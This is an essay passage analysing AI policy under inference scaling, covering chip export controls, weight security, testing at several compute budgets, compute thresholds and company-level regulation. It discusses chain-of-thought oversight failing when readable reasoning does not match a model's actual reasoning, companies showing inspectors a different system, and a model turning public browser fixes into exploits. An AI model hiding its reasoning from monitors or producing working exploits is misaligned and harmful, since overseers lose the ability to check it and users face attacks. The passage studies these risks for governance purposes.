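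If the case for export controls now rests on inference, the controls also need to cover chips that are good at running models. RAND's main example was Nvidia's H20, which China could still buy legally in early 2025. The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's computing performance, so it is a poor chip for training, but it moves data in and out of memory quickly, which matters a great deal for running models. The US restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, five months after news of the plan got out, which gave Chinese companies time to stockpile it. Allowing H20 sales let them buy the same kind of memory inside a finished chip.

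Brundage also wanted better enforcement, but with more room for civilian use. He told Schneider that the US should not have to choose between letting Nvidia sell whatever it likes and cutting China off completely. Finer-grained rules would require a better-staffed Commerce Department and possibly location trackers on chips. Without such rules, he thought, both countries lose out on beneficial uses of AI in China.

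### Competing while cooperating

Brundage argued that the US has to both compete and cooperate with China, since neither country can keep the other from having powerful AI. In the R1 post he named three areas of common interest. The two countries could jointly measure and reduce dangerous capabilities, such as help with making biological weapons. They could share what they learn about alignment, so that very sophisticated systems do not escape human control. And they could negotiate rules for military AI, eventually with verification, to avoid escalating a conflict by accident.

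Brundage accepted the popular comparison of R1 with Sputnik, but drew an unusual lesson from it. Sputnik proved that a fairly advanced country could reach orbit with serious effort, not that the Soviet Union had better technology overall. Other countries followed, and they had to share space and avoid hitting each other's satellites even as they competed.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi set a small precedent for cooperation on AI by agreeing that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. But that agreement had no means of verification, and Brundage does not say how the US could get China to accept verification while openly trying to slow China's AI industry. Export controls and cooperation are compatible in principle, just as arms control was compatible with Cold War rivalry, but the controls probably make cooperation harder.

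He also concluded that society should prepare for dangerous capabilities to spread. He wrote in the liquid essay that public safety currently depends heavily on the safeguards of a few leading companies, which will not help once less careful or malicious people have similar systems. Inference makes this more pressing because a shortage of chips restricts a country that wants to answer millions of questions a day but hardly affects a criminal who needs one good answer. Brundage therefore called for work on "AI-proofing" society, and in the interview he listed digital identity, pandemic preparedness and software vulnerabilities as areas where the West was not ready.

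### The evidence by late 2026

Followers have stayed close to the leaders, as Brundage predicted. SemiAnalysis found that open-weight models took until July 2024 to catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, released by OpenAI in March 2023. By December 2024 they had matched GPT-4o, released that May. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average lag behind the best closed models at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind on December 3 and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

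These averages may understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions, which are harder for developers to train on. The gap was smallest around the release of R1. All of these comparisons also leave out any models the leading labs have built but not released. Still, apart from the 16 months that open-weight models took to catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, all of these estimates are under a year, which fits Brundage's "typically months".

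It is harder to tell whether the controls are working, because one would expect a short lag both if they were useless and if Brundage were right. His argument implies that Chinese companies will have good models but too few chips to run them. Moonshot seems to be an example. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the company unveiled Kimi K3 on July 17, 2026, and stopped taking new subscriptions three days later because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. This counts against Miller's suspicion that Chinese demand was weak, but it does not prove that the controls caused the shortage, since American companies have also struggled to keep up with demand.

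Moonshot also had a way around the problem. It planned to release K3's weights ten days after the launch so that other organizations could run the model on their own chips, an option that Brundage's argument does not fully address. Krywko notes that this could spread K3 far beyond Moonshot's infrastructure. Releasing the weights would not give China more computing power for its own army or laboratories, and the hosts would collect much of the revenue. But a Chinese company could gain influence worldwide by having others run its model on chips that the US never allowed it to buy.

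US policy has moved away from what Brundage and RAND recommended. The government began requiring licenses for H20 sales to China in April 2025, then agreed that summer to grant them. In December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a much more powerful chip. If inference compute matters as much as Brundage thinks, the US gives up some of the advantage that is hardest for China to copy when it allows sales like these.

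Export controls offer the least protection against small-scale misuse, and there is now concrete evidence of that danger. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. It also tested GLM-5.3, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on Firefox security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks for six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

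## What should be secured, tested and regulated when capability depends on compute at use?

Brundage expected most know-how about AI to leak, but he thought companies could protect the weights of their best models. In a March 2025 post on security, he replies to people he half-jokingly calls "security doomers", who think that nobody can protect AI systems from a sophisticated state, or that trying would slow research too much to be worth it. Brundage concedes much of this. Stuxnet, a cyberattack on Iran's nuclear program, reportedly cost around a billion dollars, and a company that halved its research speed to prevent such attacks would lose to its competitors. He therefore wants companies to guard fewer things much better.

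### Are the weights worth guarding?

A model with a trillion parameters takes up a few terabytes, which is hard to copy out of a building unnoticed. If a datacenter's outgoing connection carried at most one megabyte a second, it could send about 250,000 tokens of text every second, but a thief would need 23 days to copy a two-terabyte model through it. A person can remember a new training trick and pass it on in a sentence or two, so Brundage suspects that protecting most algorithmic secrets would cost too much.

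Hardly anyone needs direct access to a model's weights. Customers, and most researchers inside the company, can query the model or train it a little further through an interface that doesn't expose the weights. Brundage compares weights to the private keys behind secure internet traffic, which would be worth billions to a thief but routinely stay safe. He wants several people to approve any transfer of weights out of a datacenter. He also wants cables that carry only certain kinds of data.

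Confidential computing, which protects data even while a chip is processing it, could not yet handle full-size models. Brundage wanted governments and philanthropists to help fund the research and open-source designs that many companies could use, because a company that bore the whole cost would fall behind.

Inference scaling weakens the argument from size, because a smaller model that reasons for longer can do some of the work of a bigger one. Ruiloba Portilla found in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026) that models have been shrinking by about 42% a year relative to the size that would make the best use of their training compute. A model a tenth as big would take a little over two days to transfer over the same cable.

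Ord doubted that the weights would stay so valuable. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, he considered a scenario in which labs stop scaling up pre-training and get their gains from inference at deployment instead. A thief would avoid paying for training but would still have to pay for inference. How much this matters depends on how many answers the thief wants. Suppose, for illustration, that training took ten trillion tokens, that each answer takes 100,000, and that every token needs about the same compute. A thief who wants a billion answers has to process another 100 trillion tokens, so stealing the model saves only about 9% of the total compute. If the thief wants only a thousand answers, it saves practically all of it.

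In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) softened the argument, saying he now thought inference scaling made weights only "somewhat" less valuable and could increase some kinds of misuse. For a thief who needs help with a biological weapon and can spend heavily on a few questions, more models become good enough to steal. Noam Brown (2026), in *RL for LLMs*, a Stanford lecture, likewise called weights "relatively less important" than before but added that securing them "still matters enormously".

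Ord's argument therefore applies best to a thief who wants to run a large AI service but is short of chips. It applies poorly to terrorists, and to a government that has the chips and lacks only the model. It also depended on pre-training having stalled, but OpenAI's pre-training has improved unusually fast since early 2026. If a lab uses long reasoning to train its next model, the benefit ends up in the weights, so a thief gets it without the compute that produced it. Given these limits, Brundage's priority still looks right.

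### Testing at more than one budget

Inference scaling makes it harder to decide which system a safety test covers. In *Why We Need to Think Bigger in AI Policy (Literally)*, Brundage points out that the same underlying model, o3, had different results at different levels of inference compute. OpenAI first released o3 inside Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports. Brundage imagines that some months later the company brings a new datacenter online and offers "Deep Research Max", which uses much more inference compute. He thinks it is arbitrary whether this counts as the same system. A regulator who has assessed only the original would therefore find it hard to say whether that assessment still applies.

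In *More compute, more capability* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the best models, given 2.5 million tokens per task, could reliably complete hacking tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, the figure rose to 14 hours. Models completed one simulated attack, which would take an expert roughly 20 hours, only when they had at least 30 million tokens. Newer models also gained more from extra compute than older ones did, so tests at a fixed budget can miss more capability with each generation. But extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, and on a healthcare benchmark every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

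Companies' own safety tests may fall well short of this. Brown told his Stanford audience that tests for catastrophic misuse typically spend less than $100 on inference, while a determined state could easily spend $10 million. In the conference talk where he proposed performance curves, he also asked for safety frameworks that allow for realistic high-compute use. Developers would have to extrapolate part of each curve, because the only sure way to find out what a model will do after a month of work is to run it for a month. Brown expects that a capability costing $1 million today might cost $100 next year, so an expensive test can give useful warning.

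The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, already addresses the use of inference compute in testing. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods for drawing out what a model can do, and adjusting inference compute is one of the examples. The tests must also match the model's expected use and the capabilities of people who might misuse it. If those people include state hackers, a $100 test is far from enough. But the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, so it doesn't require other developers to test at high compute.

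In *The Inference Gap*, a 2026 conference poster, Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can select and test for dangerous capabilities at that maximum. This would work well for Deep Research Max, since OpenAI would have to repeat the tests when it raised the limit. It would help much less with open-weight models, because whoever downloads one sets the limit.

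Longer reasoning could also make AI easier to oversee. A reasoning model does more of its work in text that people or other models can read, so a supervisor might notice a dangerous plan before the model carries it out. That only works if the text reflects how the model reached its answer. Caparelli Piochi notes that experiments have found cases where it doesn't, and that outside auditors can't see the hidden reasoning of closed models. Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that the text matches the model's real reasoning, because rewarding right answers leaves the steps unchecked. Developers might also abandon readable reasoning for something more efficient. Researchers at Meta have already tried a method called Coconut, in which the model reasons in internal numbers instead of words.

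Brundage does not discuss overseeing chains of thought in his essays on security and on organizations. This is a notable gap, because he wants outsiders to ask questions like whether a company keeps its models' reasoning readable and has somebody reading it.

### Over the line in effect but not in law

Laws on advanced AI mostly use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). President Biden's executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report models above 10²⁶ FLOP. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that none of these rules, nor the UK's emerging ones, imposes any duty tied to inference.

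Ord suggested a rule of thumb for how much this leaves out:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference.

A hundredfold increase in inference is two orders of magnitude. By this rule, it is equivalent to 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 orders of magnitude more pre-training, which is a factor of about 25 (10^1.4).

Caparelli Piochi puts the training compute of DeepSeek's R1 at about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a third of the EU threshold. If a model trained with that much compute normally answers straight away, giving it 100 times more inference compute should make it perform like a model trained with about 8.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly nine times the threshold. With 4.5 times more, it would perform like a model trained at the threshold. Legally it would stay below the threshold, because its training compute hasn't changed. R1 would probably gain much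 less from a hundredfold increase, since its published scores already include long reasoning.

The EU has another way to cover such a model. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains that Article 51 of the Act also covers models with "high impact capabilities", and that the European Commission can decide that a model has them. But someone first has to notice the model, and Caputo expected officials with limited resources to rely heavily on the compute threshold to decide where to look. He also thought they would have to stretch the phrase "cumulative compute used for training" quite far to include reasoning at the time of use.

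Ruiloba Portilla argues, in reply to Ord, that training compute still limits what inference can achieve. He compared models by training compute and tokens used, and those with more training did better at every token budget. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models were a particularly clean comparison because they came out on the same day and the larger had about nine times the training compute. The larger model scored higher at every reasoning setting. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, it also gained about five times as much from each extra token, although the smaller model gained more on another benchmark. In every period he studied, scores eventually stopped rising as models used more tokens.

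His figures also suggest that inference is a better substitute for training than he thinks. To reach 70% on a graduate-level science benchmark, models trained with around 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with around 10²⁵ needed 111,300. That is a ratio of 14 to 1, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude, though he gives it as 1.4, which would fit Ord's rule almost exactly. At the corrected rate, 100 times more inference is worth over 50 times more training, rather than 25. A rough comparison on one benchmark is not enough reason to replace Ord's number.

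The stronger part of the reply is that useful inference has a limit, but that limit is rising. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, argues that early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 stopped improving once they had used about as much compute on a task as they had in training. He thinks that within the past year labs have started to build models that keep improving well past that point, though perhaps only in some fields. Ruiloba Portilla also found that the number of tokens models can use productively has generally grown. A threshold that allowed for the effect of inference in 2025 may already be too high.

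A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. The people who drafted the EU Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. In a statement on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, they warned that the 10²⁵ threshold might soon no longer be appropriate, though it had applied to only a handful of models when the Act passed.

Adding inference compute to the total would be difficult, because the same model would then be regulated for some customers but not others. Ord pointed out that current thresholds target "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses". Ansari looked at 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference directly and found that 15 could build on technology already in commercial use. None was adequate against a capable state running its own models.

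Ord's later paper argues for keeping the training-compute thresholds because the most capable models will probably still be those trained with a lot of compute. That seems right if regulators use the thresholds to decide which models to examine first, but it would be a mistake to treat a model below them as safe.

### Regulating the company

Brundage had earlier wanted regulators to judge models by what they can do. In November 2024, he and Dean Ball commented on the first draft of the EU Code in *On the EU AI Code of Practice*. They did not discuss compute thresholds. They wanted a shorter list of systemic risks, limited to those that developers can measure before release, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They also wanted a model's risk to be judged by how much it adds to the risk from models already available. Inference scaling complicates that test because what an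 existing model can do depends on how much someone spends on running it.

By May 2025, Brundage thought that testing systems was necessary but too narrow. He wanted much more attention to assessing a company's overall safety and security practices, which is now called organization-level governance. One reason was that outside experts have limited time, and companies change their products constantly but their safety policies rarely. Anthropic had updated its policy at most four times, by his count, while the leading companies had each launched more than four systems. He had contributed to a paper on how outsiders could use internal documents and staff interviews to check whether a company follows its own policies. The results of such a review would apply to everything the company makes, including Deep Research Max.

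Examining only the AI system will also miss some risks. Whether thieves can steal the weights may depend on how quickly a company patches its software, or whether it lets employees open work accounts on their own phones. A burst of requests about flaws in an open-source program might come from the people who maintain it or from a government agency planning an attack. The text of the requests may look the same in both cases, so the company needs staff who investigate its customers.

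Internal deployment is the reason most closely tied to inference. A company might keep its best model to itself, use it to do research for the next one, and sell only smaller models distilled from it. If outsiders get involved only before a launch, they may never examine the model that matters most. Ord raises the same problem in his second paper, where he writes that inference during training counts toward the EU threshold but oversight starts only when a company puts the model on the EU market. Ansari cites a legal analysis according to which the Act applies to internally deployed systems, with narrow exceptions, though nobody has worked out what that means for inference. Either way, a company could run a very capable model in-house for months before regulators knew much about it.

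Brundage expects testing to fail in the hardest cases because of what he calls "the Volkswagen problem". Volkswagen built cars that behaved differently when they detected an emissions test. An AI company under enough pressure could likewise show inspectors a different system from the one it uses, and testing that system would not reveal the deception. Inspectors would have to look at the wider context, for example by asking whether managers had pressed engineers to cut costs or meet an unrealistic schedule. This would make deception harder but not impossible, because companies can also falsify documents and coach employees.

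Two months later, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) made a similar case in more legal detail in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They compare AI companies to banks, which can make a safe product risky overnight through a failure in their own processes. Drugs, by contrast, rarely become more dangerous after they leave the factory, so approving them one at a time makes sense. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, for example, covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research into advanced general-purpose AI. A spending threshold avoids having to decide whether training compute includes failed runs or the inference used to generate training data.

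They also have a good objection to rules triggered by dangerous capabilities, which Ord considers as an alternative to compute thresholds. If finding a dangerous capability brings a company under regulation, the company has a reason not to look for one.

Ball and Ramakrishnan mostly consider which companies a law should cover and leave the duties open, while Brundage concentrates on what to examine and proposes no legal trigger. The two proposals fit together well, but a spending threshold can leave gaps. Brundage's work on DeepSeek shows that followers can often match a leader's model for much less money, so a company that did this might stay under the $1 billion line. A group that only downloads and runs a model would not count as a developer at all.

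California's SB 53 combines the two approaches. As Ord describes, it uses a threshold of 10²⁶ training FLOP and a revenue test to decide which companies must meet its transparency requirements. Although the duties fall on companies, a developer can still escape them by staying below the training threshold and getting more from inference. Ord notes that California could not switch to a capability threshold under the current law, though the EU could under its own.

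Brundage's most ambitious idea is the "organizational safety case". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that something is acceptably safe. An organizational safety case would combine the cases for a company's individual systems with an account of how it uses its compute, independent evaluations of its security, and evidence that it would discover and fix serious violations of its own policies. That evidence would include whistleblower protections, which he and Ball had already asked the EU to strengthen in 2024.

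Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, make a concrete proposal for accounting for compute use. Companies would log all their computing work in chip-hours and publish how much goes to research, customers and other uses. Dean and Larsen want to verify a slowdown in AI development, but the same records would show how much inference a company devotes to building its next model. They concede that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but think stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%.

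Brundage would then ask how much of the world's compute belongs to organizations with strong safety cases. He describes the remaining danger as a problem of "ungovernable compute". If well-run companies held 95% of the world's chips, nobody else could run AI on a comparable scale, but the other 5% would still be enough for small-scale misuse.
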